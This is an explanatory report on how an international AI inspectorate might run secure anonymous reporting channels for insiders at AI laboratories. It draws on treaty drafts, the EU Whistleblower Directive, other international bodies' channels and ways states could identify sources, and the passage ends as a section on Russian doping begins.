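# Secure anonymous reporting channels for an international AI inspectorate

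## What the channel is for and who would attack it

An anonymous reporting channel lets a person pass information to an authority without anyone, including the authority, learning who sent it. Newspapers and some regulators run such channels today. Researchers have proposed one for an international inspectorate, which does not exist yet but would check whether states and laboratories comply with an agreement limiting AI development. Its sources would mostly work for AI laboratories or for the companies that build and supply their data centres. Some would be reporting on a project that their own government had ordered.

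### Why inspectors would want reports from employees

Large AI projects leave physical traces, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, housed in buildings that draw a great deal of power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that data centres with the capacity of more than 100,000 H100 chips, a common Nvidia model, are hard to hide. They think intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth that size. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. Their draft would also ban some research into better training methods, which a few people might carry out on ordinary hardware. The only evidence of such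 research may come from people who took part in it or saw it happen.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, lists whistleblower programmes as one of six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of mechanisms that could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully. Three layers monitor the hardware, through security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. The hardware layers still need substantial research, and until that is done a state could probably get around them. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology. It would also help protect the hardware layers, because a state would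 need accomplices to tamper with chips or fake sensor readings, and any accomplice might report it.

How many people could report a violation depends on what it is. If a laboratory lied about how it had trained a declared model, the researchers on the project might notice, and the officials who ordered the lie would know. A secret data centre involves many more people, including construction crews, guards, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and procurement staff. For scale, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini.

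Nobody knows how many violations such a programme would catch. A determined state could confine knowledge of a violation to a small group of vetted and closely watched people, and Baker and colleagues doubt that rewards and protections would reliably lead any of them to report it. They add that automation of AI research could shrink the group further. A smaller group also makes it easier to work out who reported the violation, which matters for the design of the channel.

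### Where matters stand in late 2026

No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, a gap Accascina (2026) complained about in July in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*. The nearest thing to a move toward such a body came in September, when Norway and Finland proposed an international institution that could set standards and facilitate verification. The Norwegian prime minister compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Twenty-two states signed the appeal, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy did not sign.

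Washington and Beijing have preferred to deal with each other directly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the start of their AI dialogue in September. According to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, the agenda includes sharing practices for testing models before release and a direct line for notifying each other of serious incidents, but not inspections. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes no means of checking that commitment. On the same trip, President Trump rejected every form of global AI regulation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив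 проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

The United Nations is divided too. On 25 November, one of its committees approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). An inspectorate with the right to enter laboratories therefore looks remote, and everything written about its reporting channel is a proposal.

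### The whistleblower clauses of the MIRI draft

The most detailed treaty language comes from Scher and colleagues. In their agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body acts as the inspectorate. Article X protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, such as concealed chips, prohibited training or a false declaration. This includes employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. Relatives and close associates who are at risk receive the same protection.

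States must prevent retaliation, which the article defines broadly enough to include dismissal, visa cancellation and imprisonment. Any non-disclosure or non-disparagement term that would limit a protected report is void. The technical body maintains "secure, confidential, and, optionally anonymous reporting channels", and each state sets up domestic channels that can exchange reports with them. The body and the states may disclose a source's identity only when strictly necessary and with protective measures in place. Unauthorized disclosure and mistreatment of a source both violate the agreement. States must also offer asylum or humanitarian protection to sources and their families, issue them travel documents and coordinate their safe transit.

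Scher and colleagues wrote these clauses to fill a gap they see in nuclear arms control. Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards would protect an informant from government retaliation, so any protection would have to come from that country's own law. They cite American precedents for asylum, including a 1949 law that allowed the admission of up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. They concede that the 1951 Refugee Convention may need an amendment before AI whistleblowing counts as grounds for protection.

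The clauses mostly apply after someone has identified the source. They are useful, but a ban on retaliation depends on enforcement by the government that has been hiding the violation, and asylum helps only a person who can still leave. The domestic channels are also risky, because an employee who reports through one gives the information first to the state that may be responsible.

### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

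Evidence on how sources fare is thin. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They filled in 58 fields for each case from interviews, press reports and academic work.

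Of these whistleblowers, 57% are known to have suffered retaliation, or 67% counting cases where the record is unclear. Harassment was the most common form, and four people received death threats. Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it. Thomas Tamm, who spoke to the *New York Times*, would be a third, but Beri and Baker do not count him because he had told the reporters that they did not have to go to jail for him.

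None of these figures should serve as a forecast. The authors acknowledge that the lists hold famous cases in which the report had some effect, and that a case with an anonymous source is less likely to become famous. The 13% therefore probably understates the share of sources who report anonymously. The exposure figure could be too high or too low, because the lists omit sources who stayed hidden and prompted a quiet investigation, and also anyone whom a government identified and silenced before the story came out. Almost three quarters of the cases are American, so the retaliation figure is a weak guide to what an engineer in an authoritarian state would face.

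### Encryption, metadata and anonymity sets

A channel of this kind relies partly on public-key encryption, in which the recipient creates two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the secret key can decrypt it, so a source and an inspectorate need not have met or agreed on a password. The source must still obtain the right public key, because a state that controls the network could substitute its own, read the message, encrypt it again with the inspectorate's key and pass it on.

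With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it, so the servers in between cannot read it. Encryption does not protect the message on the devices. Software that records the source's screen captures the message before it is encrypted.

Encryption hides the content of a message but not most of its metadata, such as who sent it, when, from where and how large it was. If an investigator learns from a network operator's records that one home connection sent 40 megabytes to the inspectorate's server on a Tuesday night, they have a suspect even if they can't read what was sent.

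Tor, a free network run largely by volunteers, hides part of this trail. The user's software wraps each message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of computers called relays, usually three. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the message next. The first relay has the user's address but not the destination, and the last has no record of the user. Still, the user's internet provider can often tell that somebody is using Tor, and an observer who watches both ends of the chain can match the timing and volume of the traffic going in and coming out.

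The anonymity set is everyone who could be the source, given what an observer knows. Suppose 300 people work on a project, 40 of them could have known the reported fact, and six of those 40 were using Tor on the evening the report arrived. An observer who knows all three things can narrow the set from 300 to six without breaking the encryption. Most attacks on a source work this way, by combining facts that are harmless on their own.

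### Confidential and anonymous reporting

In confidential reporting, the recipient knows the source's name and promises to keep it secret, whereas in anonymous reporting not even the recipient knows it. The MIRI draft provides for confidential channels and makes anonymity optional.

If the inspectorate knows a source's name, its staff can check that the person works where they claim to, ask for clarification, and arrange asylum if the person needs it. A named source can also prove later that they reported before they were dismissed. But a name on file can be stolen, and an official who knows it may reveal it under pressure. Anonymous reporting removes that danger and makes the other tasks harder, starting with checking whether the report is a hoax.

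In one intermediate arrangement, a source keeps a mailbox under an invented name and answers questions there. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. If the source uses a lawyer, one person outside the office knows the source's name. In all these arrangements, "anonymous" means only that the recipient does not know the name, and an employer may still deduce it from its own records.

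### Three adversaries

A suspicious employer is the weakest opponent a source is likely to face. It owns the laptops and the office network, and its logs may show who opened, copied or printed a document. It can read messages on a company device even if the messaging service encrypts them end to end. But an employer cannot normally demand records from a telephone company or follow staff home, so a report sent from a private device on a different network is harder for it to detect. Even then, one that remembers an earlier complaint has a suspect before it starts investigating, and half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first raised the problem inside their organization.

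A state that controls networks and workplaces is far stronger. It can combine the employer's logs with telephone locations, camera footage and records of internet traffic. It can stop a suspect at the border or threaten a relative. It may also block or alter the message in transit. Baker and colleagues warn that Tor and other standard tools for private communication were never meant for people who are under video surveillance or whose computers have backdoors. For such employees, they suggest routine visits to a building that the inspectors secure. They think Tor may still work for people who aren't closely watched, which could describe an electrician at a data centre better than a senior researcher.

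The most dangerous adversary is a state that infiltrates the inspectorate, which it could do by breaking into the computers, recruiting a member of staff or bugging the room where officials discuss reports. It can then learn what a report says after the inspectorate decrypts it, whatever precautions the source took on the network. The only information it cannot get is what the inspectorate never received or what no single official can unlock.

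The United States and China would not need to break into the channel under the MIRI draft, because paragraph 4 of Article X obliges the technical body to give them all the information it receives, unfiltered. An engineer's report on an American or Chinese laboratory would therefore reach the inspected state, meaning the state in whose territory or under whose control the reported activity takes place. The paragraph makes no exception for identities, which is hard to reconcile with the clause that allows their disclosure only when strictly necessary. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, a version of the same article published online, has no such paragraph. A workable channel would have to follow that version or keep names and identifying details from the technical body.

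### One report, from sending to inspection

Suppose an engineer discovers that a declared data centre is running a training job her laboratory has not declared. She could be identified from what she does before she contacts anyone. If she opens a scheduling page she does not normally use, the system records it. If she photographs the screen or copies a file, the image may show her account name, and the file may carry a mark unique to her copy.

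Next she has to find the channel. Searching for the inspectorate's address, downloading Tor or switching off her phone at an unusual time can each leave a trace. The report itself then narrows the list of suspects. Perhaps only a dozen people know an exact start time or a project's internal nickname, and her phrasing may resemble her work emails. Attached documents often contain metadata, such as the author's name and the time of the last edit.

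The report reaches the inspectorate's triage unit, the staff who sort reports and decide who else may see them. A hostile state could recruit anyone who reads the report. The unit will probably have questions, and each exchange gives someone watching the network another event to match against the engineer's movements. Anyone who intercepts the questions also learns what the inspectorate does not yet know.

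To act on the report, the triage unit must show part of it to others. Outside experts may need to judge whether the claim is technically plausible, and the body that authorizes inspections will want to see the grounds for one. In the MIRI draft, that body is an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. It approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites, only by consensus. If the site is in either country, the government under suspicion could learn the grounds before the inspectors set out.

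If the inspectors arrive and go straight to one row of machines to ask for one night's logs, the inspected state learns what they had been told and can list the people who knew it. If the visit comes a week after a meeting at which eight people first heard of the job, the list may be those eight. The engineer may have made no mistake with her software, but by then she can do nothing to lengthen the list.

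## Setting the rules for receiving and answering a report

Before an inspectorate opens a channel, its staff need written rules on who may read a report, when to answer it and what to keep. They could start from two existing standards. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) obliges the 27 member states to set up reporting channels and protect the people who use them. ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), is a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization. Both suit a source who mainly fears an employer, so several rules need changing for one who fears a government. The changes suggested below are inferences from the two standards, and no body has adopted them.

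### The two standards in outline

The Directive separates internal reporting, to one's own organization, from external reporting, to a national authority. The external rules are the closer model for an inspectorate. Each state must designate authorities to receive reports, give them adequate resources, and ensure they run independent channels with specially trained staff. An authority has seven days to acknowledge a report. It then has three months, or six in justified cases, to tell the source what it has done or plans to do, and why. It must keep a record of every report and, with some exceptions, keep the source's identity confidential.

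ISO 37002 is more general and applies to organizations of any size in any sector. Its guidelines rest on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection, and divide the work into four steps: receiving reports, assessing them, addressing them and concluding the case. Britain's national standards body still lists the July 2021 edition as current.

An ordinary employer earns trust by acting on reports and not punishing anyone for making them. The inspectorate would also have to tell people plainly when the channel is too dangerous for them to use. To be impartial, it would have to take officials with ties to the inspected state off the case. Most organizations protect people who report by stopping managers from retaliating. An inspectorate can't stop a government from arresting someone, so it would have to avoid holding or sending anything that could identify the source.

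### What the Directive does not cover

Under Article 6 of the Directive, each state decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. Anonymous sources still qualify for protection if someone identifies them later. National practice ranges from a total ban to full acceptance, according to NEIWA (2026), the network of European authorities that handle whistleblowing. NEIWA wants the EU to make acceptance compulsory. In the European Commission's view, a state that requires its authorities to take anonymous reports must also apply the Directive's other requirements to those reports, and some NEIWA members fear that this burden will deter states from requiring acceptance. The inspectorate could avoid the problem by accepting reports that leave no means of reply, and answering only sources who choose to keep a mailbox.

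National security is a larger gap. Article 3 leaves that field to the member states and does not affect their laws on classified information. Article 21 normally frees a source from liability for breaking secrecy, but that immunity has the same limits. NEIWA adds that some states exclude soldiers or intelligence staff from protection. If a government classified a secret training run, an engineer who reported it could face prosecution, and the Directive would probably not protect her. An inspectorate could not accept this exclusion, because secret state projects are among the violations it most needs to hear about.

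The Directive would not cover reports to an international inspectorate. It protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws inside their organization, to national authorities or EU bodies, or in some circumstances to the public. Unless the EU changed its law, Europeans who used the inspectorate's channel would depend on whatever protection the treaty gave them.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to reports of infringements of that Act (the text is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The EU's AI Office announced that from 2 August 2026 people who make such reports would be protected against retaliation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Before that date, people who used the office's online reporting tool relied mainly on confidentiality, the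 law journal eucrim noted. An employee of a European AI company should now have legal protection when reporting a breach of the Act, but the limits concerning national security and classified information still apply.

### How the Directive has worked so far

All 27 member states have passed laws to carry out the Directive, but none of these laws is fully compliant, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) examined the laws but not their results, because the laws had not applied for long enough, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission Report on EU Whistleblowing Directive* (2024).

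A fuller evaluation began in August 2025 (Nowers and Terracol, 2026, *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*). The Directive gave the Commission until 17 December 2025 to report. Almost a year after that deadline, on 27 November 2026, national experts met in Brussels with the preliminary findings of a supporting study on their agenda, according to Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije, *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*).

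The best-known court rulings concern states that were late to adopt whistleblower protections, so an inspectorate can learn little from them about acknowledgement or feedback. The EU Court of Justice ruled against Poland in April 2024, according to Lawyers Week's *CJEU. Five Member States are ordered to pay financial penalties*. It fined five more states in March 2025, according to Meijer (2025), *EU Court Fines Five Countries for Lacking Whistleblower Protection*. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor puts those five fines at more than 38 million euros.

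Evidence on daily practice comes mostly from authorities and campaigners. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) summarizes three recent studies. In one, Transparency International found that authorities lack resources and process few formally recognized reports. In another, the VoiceGuard project interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 lawyers, judges and other professionals in six countries, and concluded that reports to employers often disappear into a "black hole". Sixteen whistleblowers are too few to show how common this is. Official figures do not show it either because, according to NEIWA, many states send the Commission incomplete statistics that cannot be compared.

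### Receiving a report

Under Article 12 of the Directive, a channel counts as independent if it keeps information complete and confidential, denies access to unauthorized staff, and stores reports durably enough for later investigation. The test does not cover who appoints the head of the authority or who funds it. Slovakia's government moved to abolish its whistleblowing authority and retreated only after EU enforcement and a court suspension, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor. The inspectorate's founding treaty should therefore prevent any single state from controlling the triage unit's budget or appointments.

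The seven-day acknowledgement tells a source that her report has arrived. It is useless if she cannot safely log in to read it, and a message sent to her phone could expose her. Under Article 11, an authority may already skip the acknowledgement if the source asks it to or if it reasonably believes that sending one would endanger her identity. The inspectorate should make that exception its normal practice. Its server could display a receipt before she disconnects, and within seven days staff could leave a note in her mailbox saying that someone has read the report. The deadline would apply only to staff, and she could collect the note a month later or never.

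Replying on a fixed schedule could also expose a source. Article 13 requires authorities to publish their procedures and deadlines, so a state could read them. If replies always appeared on the seventh day, the state could look for employees who used Tor that evening. Staff should post replies at irregular intervals and leave them up long enough for the source to choose when to read them.

Article 12 also obliges authorities to take reports by telephone or voice message and, on request, in person. A call leaves a record with the telephone company, and the caller's voice may identify her. Some members of NEIWA want the right to refuse meetings because they can't screen the requests. The inspectorate would have another reason to refuse, because a hostile intelligence service could ask for a meeting to find out who works there. It should offer meetings only in places its inspectors control,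 such as the secured building Baker and colleagues suggest.

### Assessing it

Some NEIWA members would protect only reports with enough substance to support a reasonable suspicion. This threshold would save staff time, but it could push a source into copying documents, which may be the riskiest thing she does. Members also propose guidance on what a report should contain, which would serve an inspectorate better. The inspectorate could publish a short list of useful details, such as dates and the type of hardware, and still accept reports without attachments.

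Under Article 11, states may let their authorities deal with serious breaches first and close repetitive reports that contain nothing new. NEIWA describes people deliberately overwhelming the staff of internal channels with repeats. A government could do this on a much larger scale, or send dozens of false copies of a true report in the hope that the triage unit would dismiss the true report along with them. Staff should check each repeat for new facts before they close it. They also need a deadline of days for the first assessment, because a training run might finish before the Directive's three-month period ends.

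An authority that cannot deal with a report must pass it to the one that can and tell the source it has done so. This is sensible between ministries, but when an inspectorate receives the report, the competent authority might belong to the inspected state. Inspectorate staff should therefore pass nothing to a government unless the source has agreed to that particular transfer.

### Answering the source

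The Directive defines feedback as information about what an authority has done or plans to do, and why. Suppose the inspectorate wrote to the engineer that it would visit her data centre in May because of the scheduling records she had sent. Anyone who seized her laptop would learn that she was the source, and the laboratory would have time to clear its machines. A state could also submit false reports and study the replies. If the inspectorate explained why it had rejected one, the state would learn which claims its inspectors can check.

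A small set of standard messages would reduce both risks. Staff might tell a source only that they have read the report, have a question, are still working on the case, or have closed it. Questions are harder to standardize, and the triage unit should ask one only when the answer could change its decision.

A source who receives only short answers may conclude that nobody is acting, and then take new risks to gather more proof or go to the press. Article 15 protects a source who goes public if the authority has taken no appropriate action by the end of the three or six months. She need not wait if she has reasonable grounds to think that the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. The inspectorate should preserve this last resort, because a hostile state may have infiltrated the inspectorate itself. But a source who goes public while inspectors are preparing a visit would warn the laboratory.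 Telling her that work continues might persuade her to wait.

Investigations often last longer than six months, according to NEIWA. Some of its members want to allow up to a year for extremely complex cases, and some want a duty to update the source regularly after the first feedback. The longer limit would suit an inspectorate that must first win approval for a visit, but regular updates would not, because they would encourage the source to log in at regular intervals.

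The Directive also entitles the source to learn the final outcome. If the inspectorate publishes its findings, she can read them along with everyone else, which is safer than a private letter. Otherwise, the message telling her the case has closed should give no reasons.

### Keeping names and records

Article 16 of the Directive bars authorities from revealing a source's identity to anyone but authorized staff without the source's explicit consent. The ban also covers any information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce that identity. An inspectorate should keep this wording because it protects names and also details such as an exact start time that only a dozen people knew.

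Authorities may make an exception and disclose a source's identity when EU or national law requires it and disclosure is necessary and proportionate in an investigation or court case, for instance to let an accused person mount a defence. They must normally warn the source first and explain their reasons in writing. A hostile government could open a criminal inquiry into the leak and demand the name under its own law. The inspectorate should not recognize such a demand, and it should base its findings on evidence that its inspectors collect themselves, so that the accused state can contest that evidence rather than the source's word.

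If the police arrest a source and take her password, they can write from her mailbox and consent to her being named. Staff should therefore not accept a message from the mailbox as sufficient consent, and they should treat an unexpected offer to be named as a possible sign of arrest.

Article 18 requires authorities to record every report and to store it no longer than is necessary and proportionate. They may keep recordings or transcripts of conversations under certain conditions, which in some cases include the source's consent, and they must let her check and sign transcripts or minutes. Her signature guards against misquotation, but if the file were stolen, it would be strong evidence that she was the source. The inspectorate should therefore write unsigned summaries, store them separately from the messages, and set a deletion date for each. Article 17 bars authorities from collecting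 personal data that are clearly irrelevant to a report, and the inspectorate should extend this rule to network addresses and exact login times.

### Which rules to keep and which to change

| Rule | Source | What the inspectorate should keep | What it should change, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial handling | ISO 37002 | The principle itself | Remove officials tied to the inspected state from the case, because they could pass on the report |
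| Independent channel | EU Directive, Articles 11–12 | Restricted access and secure storage | Protect budget and appointments by treaty, because a state could otherwise starve or abolish the unit |
| Trained staff | EU Directive, Article 12 | Designated staff with specific training | Add training on surveillance and false reports, because a state may attack the channel itself |
| Anonymous reports | EU Directive, Article 6 | Protection for sources who are identified later | Always accept them, because a name on file can be stolen |
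| Classified projects | EU Directive, Articles 3 and 21 | Nothing | Drop the exclusion, because a state could classify its violation |
| Acknowledgement in seven days | EU Directive, Article 11 | The deadline for staff | Leave a note for collection and send nothing out, because a delivered message can expose the source |
| Feedback in three or six months | EU Directive, Article 11 | A first reply within three months | Use standard messages and allow a year for hard cases, because details help the inspected state |
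| Transfer to the competent authority | EU Directive, Article 11 | Secure transfer | Require the source's agreement, because the recipient may be the inspected state |
| Confidential identity | EU Directive, Article 16 | The ban on revealing indirect clues | Refuse disclosure under national law, because a government could prosecute the leak to get the name |
| Records of every report | EU Directive, Article 18 | A record of each report and a limit on storage | Take no signatures or voice recordings, because a thief could use them to identify the source |
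| Review every three years | EU Directive, Article 14 | Regular review | Review at least yearly and after any suspected breach, because attackers adapt faster |

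## What existing international bodies offer people who report in confidence

Several international bodies already run channels that an AI inspectorate could learn from. The prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court (ICC) collects information on war crimes and other atrocities. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the World Bank's integrity office and OLAF, the European Union's anti-fraud office, deal mainly with fraud and misconduct. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) takes reports of cheating in sport, and the EU's AI Office takes reports of breaches of the AI Act. The ICC and WADA come closest to the inspectorate's position, because some of their sources accuse their own governments.

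### Who may report, and whether they must give a name

Most of these channels are open to anyone. The ICC prosecutor launched the online platform OTPLink in May 2023 and invited submissions from all outside parties and witnesses. The platform has one portal for anonymous users and another for authenticated users such as member states, according to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *2023 OTP annual report* (2023). OLAF takes reports in any of the EU's 24 official languages and does not expect people to have gathered evidence, according to the *FAQs* of OLAF's Supervisory Committee.

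WADA's platform, Speak Up, also accepts reports from anyone. They may concern an athlete or, as the World DanceSport Federation's *Report Doping* notes, an anti-doping organization that breaks the rules, so a source can bypass a national agency. OIOS similarly takes reports directly. Its *What we investigate* lists an online form, a 24-hour telephone line and a postal address, and an older United Nations report confirmed, for one type of misconduct, that people can use them without an official's clearance.

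The AI Office restricts its whistleblower tool more narrowly, to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of certain AI systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies in this group. Everyone else must use a separate complaints tool and give a name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. This division may reduce irrelevant reports, although an anonymous user could falsely claim to work for a provider.

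All six bodies accept anonymous reports, some more readily than others. UN Women, which uses OIOS as its main investigator, warns that anonymous allegations are often harder to pursue. The ICC discourages anonymous reports through its internal channel for staff misconduct and requires more factual evidence before taking them further, according to its *Reporting suspected misconduct or fraud*. An inspectorate should not require this extra evidence, given the risks of copying documents.

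The ICC has also appealed to insiders directly. In late 2024 it opened a portal on the Philippine "war on drugs", aimed partly at serving and former police officers and government officials (Mateo, 2024). People could use it anonymously, in English or Tagalog, according to the Inquirer's *ICC crowdsourcing evidence vs Duterte*. The government that had run the campaign was no longer in office, so the portal is only a partial precedent for an appeal to people working on a current state project.

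Such an appeal can fail, as an earlier attempt in Afghanistan did. The prosecutor's office created a form in Dari and Pashto, but few people apart from lawyers and civil society groups knew about it, according to Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court*. An inspectorate would need to publicize its channel widely in advance, so that an engineer who discovered a violation would already know where to report it.

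### How staff reach an anonymous source again

OLAF's Fraud Notification System lets a source fill in a questionnaire, ask for continued contact with an investigator, and log on later to read any messages (OLAF, *Fraud Notification System*). OLAF (2022) compares the system to a "blind" letterbox in which both sides leave messages. OLAF expects the exchange to help investigators judge whether a report is credible and to make the system harder to abuse.

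The AI Office's tool works similarly. A source can follow the progress of her report and answer questions without giving her name, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs anti-doping programmes for sports bodies, also lets people stay anonymous while they continue to supply information. These are working examples of the mailbox the inspectorate would need.

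Other bodies rely on contact details. The World Bank's *Why should I report a concern?* asks even anonymous sources for an email address. An ordinary email account is a poor substitute for an anonymous mailbox because its provider may hold a telephone number or login records, which a state could demand. The International Orienteering Federation's *WADA launches Speak Up!* reports that WADA promises to keep whistleblowers informed if they have a contract with it. OTPLink seems designed mainly for uploading. It accepts up to 1,000 files at a time, but neither the prosecutor's launch statement nor his office's 2023 report mentions a mailbox for anonymous users.

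OTPLink also has a technical problem that an inspectorate should avoid. It sensibly rejects browsers without modern encryption, but the ICC's error page warns that a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's network address from the sites she visits, may block the connection. The page suggests trying another device or network. A source who follows that advice might switch off her VPN or borrow a colleague's computer. Before opening a channel, the inspectorate should test it with the privacy tools its sources are likely to use.

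### Who reads the reports

The ICC's figures show how much irrelevant material a public channel can attract. OTPLink received 10,528 submissions in its first four and a half months. The prosecutor's office classed 92% of them as general communications and counted 99, or about 1%, as evidence relevant to a situation. According to its report *The law in action* (2024), the office received 74,803 submissions containing 401,488 files in the year to October 2024, and almost 80% of the submissions were general correspondence.

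The International Criminal Court currently receives about 160 submissions a day, according to Molitor (2026) in *Preliminary examinations and investigations*. Molitor heads the unit that examines submissions unrelated to an open investigation. The rest go to the team handling the relevant investigation. Software translates and summarizes the material and detects objects in images. Molitor's unit then sets aside reports that contain too little information or clearly fall outside the court's jurisdiction.

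An inspectorate would probably receive fewer reports than a court that covers wars on several continents, but it might have to deal with deliberate flooding. Just Security warns that a state could feed false material to the ICC's software, for example by altering a uniform or a face in an image. It also warns that too much suspicion can discredit genuine evidence. Automatic summaries could omit the odd technical detail that shows a report came from an insider, so inspectorate staff should read the original of any report that might concern a violation.

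The choice of supplier matters too. The ICC built its system with Microsoft, Accenture and their joint venture Avanade. An inspectorate that used a commercial AI model to sort its reports might send an accusation to the company accused, so it would have to run any such software on its own machines.

The other bodies receive fewer complaints or publish less about their workload. The World Bank (2022) reports that its integrity office received 3,380 complaints in its 2022 financial year, or about nine a day. Comparable counts for OIOS, OLAF, WADA and the AI Office are hard to find.

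At the World Bank, intake staff first check that a complaint falls within the office's remit, then assess whether it is credible and serious enough to investigate. They redirect other complaints within the Bank or to outside bodies, according to the World Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency*. At OLAF, administrative staff record every message, specialists analyse some of them, and investigators take a few further. This suits a large caseload but gives clerical staff access to every message. An inspectorate would do better to have a small team both record and assess reports. It could also copy the rule in OIOS's *How we investigate* that investigators must disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw if a personal interest could prejudice the case.

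### What protection they promise

These bodies most often promise confidentiality. The World Bank will not disclose information that could identify a person who asks to be a confidential witness. EU staff rules also protect employees who report to OLAF from reprisals, though OLAF admits that some may still hesitate to make contact. People who use the AI Office's tool have had legal protection against retaliation since August 2026, within the limits described earlier. Protection for Americans is less clear. AIWI, an organization that helps AI whistleblowers, notes that they may qualify for protection by the US securities regulator and advises insiders to find a lawyer before contacting the AI Office.

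The ICC offers the most physical protection. A security unit in the prosecutor's office assesses threats to witnesses and assigns a protection officer to each investigation. In an emergency, it can call on the court's witness section or the countries hosting the witnesses. It may also move people away from a threat. But the unit's responsibility begins only when the office has made contact with a witness, so someone who uploads a file anonymously and has no further contact with the office gets no such help.

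Anti-doping and anti-corruption bodies have also had to consider the danger to people who report. ITA's *Proactive Reporting Policy* (2023) covers physical protection, outside legal help and counselling. The World Bank once considered a global witness protection programme because some potential sources feared for their safety, according to GlobalCapital's *World Bank mulls witness protection scheme*. Any such programme needs governments willing to admit the people it relocates.

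| Body | Who may report | How it can answer an anonymous source | Who handles the report first | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC prosecutor | Anyone | No mailbox mentioned at launch | Investigation team or preliminary examination unit, helped by software | Physical protection once in contact |
| OIOS | Anyone, about UN misconduct | Through any contact details the source leaves | Investigations Division | Confidentiality |
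| World Bank | Anyone, about Bank projects or staff | By email | Intake staff of the integrity office | Confidential witness status |
| OLAF | Anyone, about fraud against the EU | Mailbox | Administrative staff | Confidentiality, and staff rules for EU employees |
| WADA | Anyone, about doping | Updates for sources under contract | Intelligence and investigations department | Confidentiality, and contract terms for some sources |
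| EU AI Office | People professionally connected to a provider | Mailbox | AI Office staff | Confidentiality, and EU law against retaliation |

### How insiders reach nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are the closest models for an AI inspectorate. Neither is known for a public channel through which an engineer could report her own government. Their internal oversight offices deal with misconduct inside the organizations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a member state can request a challenge inspection. Either body may have unpublished arrangements for handling a letter from an insider, but the insider would have to guess what they are.

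Inspectors have tended to receive insiders' information indirectly or after the insider has fled. Governments pass on intelligence, some of it from people inside the programme. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz at a press conference in 2002. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, gave his account to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995 and spoke to international inspectors there. He returned to Iraq the next year and was killed within days.

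With these routes, a rival government or a newspaper receives the source's account first and decides what to pass on, and the accused state can dismiss the result as propaganda. A direct channel would give the inspectorate an account that no other government had edited, and staff could ask the source questions directly.

### The Russian doping disclosures

The sources who exposed Russian doping faced a problem much like that of an AI engineer reporting a state project. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules for testing athletes and monitors national agencies, but those agencies do much of the testing. In Russia, the national agency and the Moscow laboratory were complicit in the doping.

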